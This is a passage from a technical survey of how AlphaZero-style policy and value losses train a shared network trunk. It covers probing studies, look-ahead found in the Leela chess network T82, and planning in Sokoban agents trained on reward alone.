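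The swap isolates the value function's effect on play, but does not show why the function became more accurate. The two programs differ in where their labels come from, how their training games are played, and what their network bodies are trained to predict. In training, value iteration makes a random move on 30% of turns and otherwise plays the best move found by looking one step ahead, while AlphaZero searches. Value iteration also has no policy head, so its network body is trained only on the value target. The random moves give it a wider range of positions. Unlike exploratory moves in AlphaZero, they do not affect the labels of earlier positions, because the maximum over possible moves does not depend on which move the program then plays. Training one network on each kind of target, using the same games, would show how much the label contributes.

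None of the 20 value iteration runs diverged in either game, even though the method combines a neural network, bootstrapped targets and data from a player other than the one it evaluates. That combination can make training diverge. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate one move earlier, but they did not test this.

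The comparison was repeated on artificial games, which are randomly generated trees whose exact values are known from their construction. A position in these games is only a list of the moves so far, so there are no board patterns to learn from. Value iteration again had the lower value error, whether the trees were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The difference in move quality was smaller in the deep, narrow trees, where a search can make up for poor evaluations.

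Othello and 9×9 Go have no practical solver, so value iteration was tested against MiniZero, a published AlphaZero implementation, running 200 simulations per move. Value iteration looked only one move ahead and lost in both games. But MiniZero's search became stronger when it used value iteration's evaluations instead of its own. The MiniZero networks were already trained, so the comparison did not equalise training data or computation. The method has not been tested on chess or full-size Go.

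## The shared layers, which receive both training signals

Each head of an AlphaZero-style network learns only from its own target, but the trunk, which contains most of the layers, affects both outputs, so every training step adjusts it for both targets. The policy head can therefore use features the trunk learned for predicting game results, and the value head can use features the trunk learned for matching the search.

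### The trunk's gradient

Write φ for the trunk's parameters, and give the policy and value losses the weights w_p and w_v. For one training example, and leaving out the small penalty on parameter size, the gradient with respect to φ is

w_p · Σ_a (p(a) − π(a)) ∇_φ h(a) + w_v · 2(v − z) ∇_φ v,

where h(a) is the policy head's logit for move a. Each term multiplies an error at an output by the sensitivity of that output to the trunk's parameters. The policy term pulls the trunk toward imitating the search, and the value term is model-free pressure.

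In the three-move example, the policy errors are 0.35, 0.20 and −0.55, whatever the result of the game. If the value head predicts 0.20, the factor 2(v − z) is 2.4 when the player to move loses and −1.6 when that player wins. A single result can therefore produce a larger error than the whole policy target, but the errors from wins and losses mostly cancel. If the mean result is 0.26, the factor averages only −0.12 over many games. Even when the value head predicts the mean exactly, its prediction differs from every individual win and loss, so the value term can stay large in single examples while adding mostly noise.

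AlphaGo Zero's value head ends in a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies the gradient by 1 − v². If the game is lost and v was 0.20, the gradient passed back through the tanh has a magnitude of about 2.3. If the head had confidently predicted a win, with v at 0.99, the magnitude would be only about 0.08. A confident mistake in the value head therefore does little to change the trunk. The policy loss doesn't have this problem, because its gradient on each logit is always the full difference between p(a) and π(a).

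A policy target is more detailed than a value target. In Go, it contains 362 probabilities, so it can raise the logit for one point on the board and lower the logits for others, while a game result can only raise or lower v. This detail makes the policy gradient more specific, since different moves can depend on different features in the trunk. It doesn't make the gradient larger, because the absolute policy errors add up to at most 2 regardless of the number of moves.

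The value term also has fewer independent targets, because all the positions in a game share one result. This hardly matters within a single AlphaGo Zero batch, whose positions come almost entirely from different games. Over many batches, though, the network sees the same results again with other positions from those games, and memorising them teaches the trunk little that applies to new games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, limited this reuse to an average of at most 30 positions per game. Trudeau and Bowling argue that the shortage of independent results can slow the value head's training and, because the search relies on the value head, the policy's improvement.

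The two terms can also point in opposite directions for some parameters and partly cancel, so the trunk's gradient does not divide neatly into percentages. It would be useful to measure the average length of each term and the angle between them at several layers and stages of training. This would require only two backward passes on the same batch, one for each loss. No such measurement appears to have been published for an AlphaZero-style network. Wang (2021) knew of no in-depth study even of how the two losses contribute to playing strength when writing *Searching by learning*, a doctoral thesis on self-play in small games.

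Neumann and Gros point out that replacing a trained value head with a random function makes the search player almost random, while replacing the policy head with equal probabilities for all moves weakens it only somewhat. This comparison shows how much the search depends on each head's output, but it doesn't measure how much each loss shaped the shared layers. The policy loss could still have produced most of the features that the value head uses.

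### How the loss weights change the balance

The balance between the two losses depends only on the ratio of their weights, because doubling both weights has nearly the same effect as doubling the size of each training step. Silver and colleagues considered AlphaGo Zero's equal weights reasonable because game results are always −1 or +1, which keeps the value loss on a moderate scale. Equal weights do not make the two gradients equal in the trunk. The unweighted sum is still a standard choice, and the baseline program in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses it with a shared trunk. Other implementations, such as the one in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), make both weights adjustable.

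When DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games, it used the human player's move as the policy target and gave the value loss a weight of only 0.01. In the three-move example, this would reduce the value factor after a loss from 2.4 to 0.024, far below the policy errors. DeepMind chose the low weight to avoid the overfitting seen in AlphaGo's earlier value network, whose squared error was nearly twice as high on new games as on its training games. With a shared trunk and the low weight, the error was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones.

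One explanation is that the trunk learned most of its features from the policy loss, and the value loss was too weak to make it memorize the results of individual games. However, DeepMind changed the architecture and the value loss's weight together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change helped. The low weight also slows learning in the value head, because it scales the gradient for all the parameters that affect v.

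### One trunk or two

AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks. To find out whether combining them helped, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the last 2 million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two used AlphaGo Zero's residual layers and two used AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers. In each pair, one network had a shared trunk and the other had a separate trunk for each head. All four used the same loss, which weighted the policy and value terms equally. Each network then guided AlphaGo Zero's search in matches with five seconds per move.

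| Effect of sharing the trunk | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting professionals' moves | Slightly lower |
| Error in predicting the results of professional games | Lower |
| Playing strength with search | About 600 Elo points higher |

Switching from plain to residual layers also added more than 600 points. Because all the networks learned from the same games, the benefit of sharing could not have come from better training data.

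Some of the improvement came from speed. A program with two trunks has to evaluate both to get a prior and a value for a position, so it completes fewer simulations in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that training for two objectives regularises the network toward "a common representation that supports multiple use cases". They did not report matches with equal numbers of simulations, which would have separated the two effects. The lower value error supports their explanation, since speed cannot affect it. It also fits the idea that the policy loss, with its richer targets, gives the trunk features that help the value head.

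The slightly lower move accuracy is harder to interpret, because the test compared the policy head's predictions with human professionals' moves, while the head was trained to match AlphaGo Zero's search. The two can differ considerably. In another experiment, a network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of professional moves, while one trained by self-play for three days predicted 49.0%. Yet when both programs used search, the self-play program had overtaken the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Sharing a trunk may have made the policy head slightly worse at matching its own targets, but this test cannot establish that.

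### Policy and value heads that disagree

The policy and value heads can disagree even though they share a trunk. The loss compares each head with its own target and has no term for consistency between them. Grupen and colleagues found large value errors in a program that played tic-tac-toe optimally. They also found positions where the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

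To measure such disagreement, they turned the value head into a policy. For each legal move a, they evaluated the position it leads to and computed

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ_b e^v(b),

where v(a) is the value of the resulting position. They then calculated KL(π‖π_v), the divergence of this one-step value policy from the search's visit distribution π.

In larger games, they looked for positions where the value head failed. They had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search rated least likely, and kept the endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1. This gave 10,241 positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. They then tested a modified training method, VISA-VIS, on the same positions.

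| Game and program | Average value error | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS | 1.20 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, AlphaZero | 2.36 | 0.975 |
| Connect Four, VISA-VIS | 1.29 | 0.425 |

VISA-VIS keeps the usual loss but changes the training data. In self-play it sometimes draws moves from π_v instead of from the search, which takes the program into positions it would otherwise miss. It also adds rotated, reflected or colour-reversed copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value differs most from the original's.

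The AlphaZero figures do not describe typical positions, because Grupen and colleagues selected positions with large value errors. The divergence can also be well above zero when the search and the value head agree completely. Values lie between −1 and 1, so π_v can make one move at most about 7.4 times as likely as another. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and the value head evaluates all seven correctly. π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 55%, so if the search puts all its visits on that move, the divergence is 0.59.

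This bias may explain a result from ordinary tic-tac-toe. A version of AlphaZero that started its games from random positions had almost no large value errors, yet its divergence was higher than standard AlphaZero's. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. But a search that concentrates its visits on one move would produce the same pattern even if the values were perfectly consistent.

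The measure also compares the value head with the search, not with the raw policy head. The search uses the rules and values from deeper positions, so its result can differ from a one-step evaluation even if the two heads agree. The individual positions where the policy head picks a winning move and the value head predicts a loss are therefore clearer evidence that the heads can contradict each other. The trunk may contain a feature for the winning threat that only the policy head uses, or the value head may use the same features but combine them badly. Grupen and colleagues did not examine the trunk, so their results do not distinguish these explanations.

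### When concepts appear in the trunk

Researchers can look for features in the trunk with probes, which are small, usually linear models trained to predict a human concept from one layer's activations. Applying probes to copies of the network saved during training shows roughly when the concept becomes easy to predict from that layer.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero program for 9×9 Hex that used an eight-layer network and ran 64 simulations per search. They chose nine concepts from Hex strategy. One is the bridge, two stones with two possible connecting cells between them, so that if the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. For each concept, they trained probes on about 2,000 artificial boards and tested them on about 500. As a control, they trained other probes on scrambled boards, where the concept has no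 meaning in the game.

They also tested whether the program could use each concept. For most concepts, they built 100 boards on which the program would win if it played the moves the concept requires and lose otherwise. They tested both the search and the raw policy head on these boards at about 20 stages of training. The search began to pass more often about halfway through training, and the policy head improved later. Performance on the tests began to improve before the probe results did, although both levelled off near the end of training.

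Lovering and colleagues propose that the search finds a concept first and the trunk learns it as the policy head is trained to match the search. The order of events fits this account. On these boards the win is only a few moves away, so a search can often find it by playing out moves under the rules, even if the trunk has no feature for the concept. Lovering and colleagues also note that the value loss could have built the feature first, which would have let the search use the concept.

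The value loss could have contributed even though the search improved first. Once the search starts completing bridges, players with bridges win more games, so recognising bridges helps the network predict the value target. The policy target changes at the same time, so both losses start to favour the same feature. The timing is also uncertain, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. The policy head had begun to rate the correct moves well above average before it chose them reliably.

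The program learned less about dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, it still played pointless moves in about a quarter of these tests. Neither target does much to discourage these moves, because a player who is already winning can fill a dead cell and still win, and the search finds nearly equal values for many moves. Lovering and colleagues point out that the program gets no reward for winning sooner.

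McGrath and colleagues trained a 20-block AlphaZero chess network for a million steps and probed every block for chess concepts at many stages of training. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a traditional chess program. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For comparison, they also trained probes on the network's input and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

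Starting at about 32,000 training steps, many concepts became easier to predict. After 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth block accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Some concepts, including threats and differences in piece counts, were easiest to read in an early block and harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts in intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them differently.

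They also examined each head's output during training. A simple model that predicted the value head's output from human concepts relied on material (the value of the pieces on the board) from about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. The policy head learned standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, so the value head seems to have used material before the policy head learned these openings.

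This sequence is consistent with either loss having taught the trunk about material, because a feature for material helps to predict both who will win and which captures the search will prefer. The same ambiguity applies to threats of checkmate, which probes detected more accurately in successive blocks. McGrath and colleagues connect this improvement with the policy loss, which indirectly trains the network to predict the consequences of its moves. But a threat of checkmate is also strong evidence about who will win, so the value loss rewards detecting it too.

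Neither study can show which loss produced a feature, because every network in both studies was trained on both losses. Both groups also acknowledge that their probes do not establish causation. A probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and the network may not use what the probe finds. Altering the activations and checking whether the outputs change would show which head uses a feature in the trained network, but not which loss produced it.

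### Experiments that could separate the two losses

To find out where a feature comes from, researchers would need to change the gradients that reach the trunk during training. They could do this in several ways:

- **Separate trunks.** One trunk learns only from the policy target and the other only from the value target. Probes on both show which concepts each loss can produce alone.
- **A blocked gradient.** The heads share a trunk, but the training program stops one head's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. If it blocks the value gradient, the value head still learns to read the trunk, while only the policy loss shapes the trunk's features.
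- **A removed loss.** One loss gets a weight of zero, so its head does not learn at all.

If a concept appears when the shared layers receive only the policy gradient, but not when they receive only the value gradient, the policy loss is enough to produce it and the value loss is not, at least under those training conditions. If it appears with either gradient alone, both losses could have contributed to it in the ordinary network. If it appears only with both gradients together, it can't be attributed to just one of the losses.

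Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, removed one loss at a time in Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, a game of four in a row on an open board. They used 5×5 and 6×6 boards and trained eight programs for each game and loss. Besides the policy loss alone, the value loss alone and the usual sum, they tried multiplying the losses. Writing l_p and l_v for the two losses, the product has the gradient

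l_v · ∇l_p + l_p · ∇l_v,

so each loss acts as the weight on the other's gradient. When the value error is small, for example, the policy gradient also becomes small.

Wang and colleagues found that no loss was best in every game. According to their text and conclusions, the value loss alone produced the strongest players in 6×6 Othello and both sizes of Connect Four, although a figure caption lists the policy loss as best in those games. The policy loss alone was best in Gobang, and the choice made little difference in 5×5 Othello. They still recommend the sum of the two losses as a compromise when nothing is known about the game. The boards were small enough for a 100-simulation search to reach the end of many games, so an untrained head may have been less harmful than it would be in chess or Go.

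They measured losses and playing strength but did not probe the trunk, and losses alone can be misleading. In 5×5 Connect Four, training only on the policy loss reduced the value error from 1.0 to about 0.2, even though the value head received no training. This drop more likely came from an increase in draws than from the trunk learning to evaluate positions, because an untrained head that predicts values near 0 is nearly correct when a game is drawn. In 5×5 Othello, where the odd number of squares makes draws unlikely, the value error stayed at 1.0.

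Removing a loss during self-play also changes the training data. A program with an untrained value head searches differently, plays different games and produces different visit counts. A concept might be missing from the network because the policy loss cannot produce it, or because the games no longer contain positions where it matters. Training every network on the same stored games avoids this problem. DeepMind's comparison of shared and separate trunks did this, so probing the separate trunks would have shown which concepts each loss produced.

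Such an experiment would need several networks for each condition, because training runs can differ by chance. In the chess study, McGrath and colleagues compared the policy heads of four AlphaZero runs in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two runs gave one standard reply a probability above 85%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. The concepts the researchers probed developed much more consistently across two runs. The proposed experiment would also need to compare the networks at several stages of training, because a trunk that receives only one gradient may learn the same feature more slowly.

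## What look-ahead found in these networks shows about their training

Which training signal produced a feature matters most for look-ahead, the use of future moves to choose the present one. Look-ahead learned from wins and losses alone would be evidence that reward can produce planning. The best-known example in chess was found in T82, a Leela Chess Zero network, but T82 learned from the output of a search.

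### Look-ahead in T82

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied T82's policy output, using one evaluation per position and no search. T82 is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. T82's score for a move depends only on the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The researchers guessed that T82 might also store information about future moves in the activations of those moves' squares.

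The researchers needed positions in which look-ahead would help, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best continuation. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the first player's next move.

The researchers discarded a puzzle if a weak network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required T82 to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes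 it.

In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. A pawn takes it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If T82 finds the knight move by looking ahead, the information it stores at h4 should affect its choice.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that made T82 stop favoring the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle, replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how much the log-odds of the winning move fell. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability T82 gives the move.

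At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers also studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. The head with the largest effect was L12H12, head 12 in layer 12. For each position, a head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, attention weights, one for each pair of squares. The researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. This lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero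 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a rook along its rank and file. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from that move's destination square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

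Given the first move's destination, a probe trained on T82's activations after layer 12 correctly predicted the third move's destination in 92% of puzzles. Probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network reached only 15%. The patching and attention experiments indicate that T82 also uses this information.

Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm or test whether T82 compares several lines of play. Most of the effects were much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. The puzzles are also unusually tactical, so the results do not show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions.

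### Longer lines and a larger network

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's destination affected T82's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination poorly, though better than probes trained on a random network did. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

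The results depended strongly on the type of puzzle. L12H12 had an average effect of 0.73 in puzzles where the first two moves share a destination and the third goes elsewhere, but had less effect in other types. When all three moves had different destinations, no single head had a strong effect. Some heads also behaved differently when a checkmate was near. This variation suggests that T82 has several specialised mechanisms rather than one procedure for every position.

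Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Changing the squares that mattered for one line often led T82 to choose the other. This is evidence that it considers more than one continuation, which the original experiments had not tested.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined BT4, a larger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with models that describe each position with a few active features. Some features detect simple facts, such as where the opponent's queen is, while others represent possible future moves. One feature marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could threaten check within two moves, and it matched this description in 98.3% of the sampled cases.

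To find out which features support a move, the researchers suppressed them one at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The researchers found features for the bishop that supports the queen and for the defensive coverage of a black rook on f7. They attributed the checkmating move's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence around White's pawn on g2.

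BT4 processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways, which fits Cruz's evidence that T82 considers alternatives. But a network can find a checkmate in one move without representing its own later moves, so the evidence for look-ahead over several moves still comes mainly from T82.

### How T82 learned

Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix that T82 learned by supervised learning from searches that an earlier model had guided, so it did not train in a self-play loop of its own. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network had the same two targets as AlphaZero, visit shares and game results.

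The original T82 network takes in the current position and the seven before it, so Jenner's team would have had to invent a plausible history for every altered puzzle. Instead, they fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without this history. The new version was as strong as the original, and some of the attention heads they had already studied seemed to serve the same function as before.

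T82's own moves therefore never affected the result of a game during the main part of its training. The results in its value target came from games in which another player used search to choose the moves.

### Whether reward alone could explain the finding

T82 might look like a network that learned to plan because planning wins games. Jenner and colleagues do not claim this, and there is a simple argument against reading their results that way:

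1. A search computed T82's policy target.
2. In hard positions, information about future moves helps the network match that target.
3. The experiments measured changes in the policy output, which learned from that target.

If all this is true, learning to imitate search is enough to explain the look-ahead. Researchers could then expect to find look-ahead in T82 whether or not reward alone can produce planning, so finding it would not help answer that question.

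The best-supported claim is that a search computed the target, since the two papers that describe T82's training agree on it. Game results affected the search indirectly, because they had trained the value head that evaluated its positions. But they influenced T82's policy head through simulated continuations, not through rewards for T82's own moves. Therefore, even if the rest of the argument fails, T82 did not learn from reward alone.

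### Whether the policy target rewards look-ahead

A simple example shows how a hard position affects the policy loss. Suppose a sacrifice works in half of a group of similar positions, depending on whether a rook can reach a certain square on the third move. The search gives the sacrifice 90% of its visits when it works and 2% when it fails.

A policy head that does not distinguish the two positions minimizes its average loss by giving the sacrifice a probability of 46% in both. If the other legal moves count as a single alternative, this loss is about 0.48 higher than if the policy head matched each target exactly. Any computation that detects whether the rook can reach the square reduces the loss.

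The benefit also depends on how common such positions are. If they made up 1% of the training examples, detecting the rook's move would lower the average loss by only about 0.005. Using the same capacity for something else might reduce the loss more. Nobody has measured how often T82's training positions had this structure.

A more serious objection is that the target gives only the right first move, so T82 could have learned to recognise that move without representing the later moves that justify it. For example, it might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. Patching h4 would lower the probability of the sacrifice in that case too, because the pattern depends on information about that square.

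The experiments make a purely pattern-based explanation less likely, but they do not rule it out. The weak network's failures exclude only patterns simple enough for a network of 390,000 parameters to learn. The heads that follow piece movements are stronger evidence, because blocking them cut off information about the consequences of having the piece on its future square. A network that matched a fixed pattern to choose the first move would need that information less.

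The argument about reward depends only on whether information about future moves helps T82 match the target, not on whether T82 copied the search procedure. Such information plausibly helps with either kind of computation.

### Whether the look-ahead belongs to the policy head

Jenner and colleagues used T82's policy output both to choose puzzles and to measure the effects of their interventions. Cruz did the same, and Lin and colleagues traced the features that change the probability of a move. These measurements show that the policy head uses look-ahead information, but not that the policy loss taught the network to compute it.

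All the mechanisms that Jenner's team found are in the trunk, which the policy and value losses both train. The value loss also rewards look-ahead. In the earlier example, distinguishing positions where a sacrifice works from similar ones where it fails lowered the mean squared error by 0.49. The value loss may therefore have produced some of the look-ahead that the policy head uses, either alone or together with the policy loss.

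This weakens the claim that T82 learned to look ahead by imitating a search, but it does not support the idea that reward alone was responsible. The value head learned to predict the results of another player's games. Those results are a model-free signal, but the training never rewarded T82 for winning.

Researchers could first test whether the value output also depends on look-ahead. They would need to alter winning positions so that they become draws or losses while a weak network's evaluation hardly changes. They could then patch the third move's destination square and measure the change in T82's predicted chance of winning. If the change was large, both heads would be using information about the future move, although the test would not show which training loss had produced the look-ahead.

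No published paper appears to report this experiment. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* used the value head to compare the positions after two different moves, in puzzles where the network finds the solution and then drops it. The head received each later position as input, so the comparison does not test whether it looks ahead from the original position.

### Planning in agents trained without search targets

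Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Two research groups have looked for planning in agents that learned the game from reward.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. Its network has three recurrent layers, runs them three times before each action, and keeps its memory from one action to the next. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step.

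The training algorithm, IMPALA, is an actor-critic method. It makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow are better than the value head predicted. The value target combines observed rewards with the value head's later predictions. Neither the action update nor the value target includes a simulated continuation. After 250 million steps of play, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

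Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that the probe finds. Probes that read a 3×3 patch of the second layer's activations scored 0.93 to 0.94 for each of the four directions. The same kind of probe scored 0.40 to 0.42 on the raw board, so most of the information came from the agent's own processing.

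The probes also showed that the agent extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to improve its plan. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the point when the probes could first decode its plans well.

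To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it plan the long route, and counted a success only if it solved the level by that route. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three layers.

| Change to the plan | With trained probes | With random probes |
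|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another agent with the same architecture, trained with IMPALA for 2 billion steps. They found that individual channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, store the plan directly. Each of these channels corresponds to a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there.

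When they cleared the stored contents of 59 plan channels at each step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. In another test, they edited the box channels to make the agent take a different action, and it did so in 86.3% of cases.

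The weights between these channels explain much of the algorithm. Some extend a path by one square in the direction of movement, so they encode part of the game's rules, even though the agent was never given a model of them. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels suppress one another until one route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more training runs.

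### What the comparison supports

The Sokoban agents show that a network can learn to plan without a search supplying its targets. They are much better evidence than T82 that reward can produce planning, because they were trained on reward. They also make it harder to attribute T82's look-ahead to imitation of search, because if a model-free signal can produce planning in Sokoban, the game results in T82's value target might have helped to produce it in chess.

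The comparison cannot show how much search targets contribute, because almost everything else differs too:

| | T82 | Sokoban agents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy signal | Visit shares from another player's searches | Rewards from the agent's own play |
| Value signal | Results of another player's games | Rewards and the agent's own later predictions |
| Opponent | Yes | No |
| Feedback during play | None before the end of the game | Points for each box |
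| Computation per move | One pass through 15 layers | Three passes through three layers, plus memory |

Some of these differences probably make planning easier to learn in Sokoban. A route stays valid as long as the agent follows it, whereas a chess opponent can force a new plan at every turn. The Sokoban agent's memory also lets it continue a plan it has already started, while the version of T82 in these experiments has to work everything out from the current position.

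The architecture does not seem to be essential. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that makes only one pass per step, and in one with an ordinary residual network, the type of trunk AlphaZero uses. They found similar evidence in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Changing only the targets

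A cleaner test would train one architecture on one set of chess positions and vary only the targets. The positions could come from stored self-play games, with four kinds of training:

- The policy head learns the visit shares from a search of each position.
- The value head learns the results of the original games, which both sides played with search.
- The value head learns the results of new games, which a raw network plays from each position without search.
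- The policy head learns from the first move of each new game, with REINFORCE updates based on that game's result.

The last version is the closest to the Sokoban agents. The positions would stay the same only if the raw network that plays the new games stayed fixed, and that network must not have learned from a search. Otherwise, search would still affect the results.

The researchers would then run the same look-ahead tests on every network. For a network with only a value head, they would need the version that measures its evaluation. Such a network could choose moves by evaluating the position after each legal move. The researchers should use only puzzles that all the networks solve and compare networks of similar strength. Otherwise, one kind of training might appear to produce more look-ahead just because it produced a better player. They would also need to repeat each kind of training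 several times.

If the third move's destination mattered only in the networks trained on visit shares, that would be good evidence that imitating a search produces look-ahead in chess. If it mattered just as much in the networks trained on the results of games played without search, game results would be enough to produce look-ahead. If it mattered in the networks trained on visit shares and in those trained on the results of games played with search, but not in those trained on the weaker games without search, the strength of the play behind the target would be more important than the target's form.

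No published paper appears to have done this. The closest is *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which trained one transformer design for two purposes. The Leela version learned from games played with search, and the Maia-3 version learned to predict people's moves in online blitz chess. The two versions were trained on different positions, and Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as input. Human players look ahead too, so their moves are not a search-free target.

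Researchers have begun to study Maia-3's internal computation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work on an attention head that suppresses aimless knight moves in the smallest version of Maia-3. Running Jenner's tests on Maia-3 and a Leela network of similar size would be a useful first step, but any difference in the results could come from the networks' training positions as well as their training targets.

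Miłosz and colleagues changed the training signal for a single network, BT4, by fine-tuning it for about 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles with a checkmate in four rose from 77% to 81%. The gains came from puzzles where the original network already ranked the solution second or third. The fine-tuned network solved no puzzle where the original gave the solution less than about 5% probability.

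Reward therefore seems to have promoted moves that BT4 had already learned to consider. The fine-tuning also penalised the network for dropping moves that the original network favoured, which would tend to preserve what it had learned from search. Testing for look-ahead before and after the fine-tuning could show whether reward strengthens it. Finding out whether reward creates look-ahead would require a network trained from scratch.

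## When the network disagrees with its target

T82 sometimes chooses the wrong move in puzzles where its look-ahead works. Its earlier layers favour the winning move, but its final output favours another. A search like the ones it learned from would pick the winning move. So knowing a network's target is not enough to predict its play in every position, and a bad move does not show that the target was bad.

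### Three sources of error

The policy loss is an average over the training positions:

average loss = Σ_s d(s) · [H(π_s) + KL(π_s‖p_s)].

Here d(s) is the share of training examples that come from position s, π_s is the search's visit distribution there, and p_s is the policy head's output. A wrong move in position s can have three causes:

- The target favours the wrong move, for example because the value head overrated the positions after it. A network that matches this target repeats the mistake.
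- The target would be right, but positions like s are missing from the training data or very rare. The loss then hardly depends on the output for s, which follows from what the network learned elsewhere.
- The target is right and such positions are common, but the network still does not match it. It may be too small, or need more training, or be unable to correct this error without causing others.

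Rerunning the training search on the position shows whether the target is wrong. If the target is right, researchers can check whether the network also makes errors on similar positions in the training data. Errors there would suggest that the problem lies in the network. If the network makes errors only on unfamiliar positions, adding such positions and their targets to the training data should remove the errors.

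### Solutions that later layers drop

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a choice of move from every layer of T82 in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), since revised as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. To read a layer, they switch off everything later layers would add, keep the rescaling steps between layers, and pass the result to the policy head.

In a tournament between these readings, playing strength rose from 609 Elo points after the first layer to 1,670 after the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the full network. The final layer therefore improves T82's play greatly overall. In individual puzzles, though, the preferred move often changes from layer to layer, and it can change from the correct move to a wrong one.

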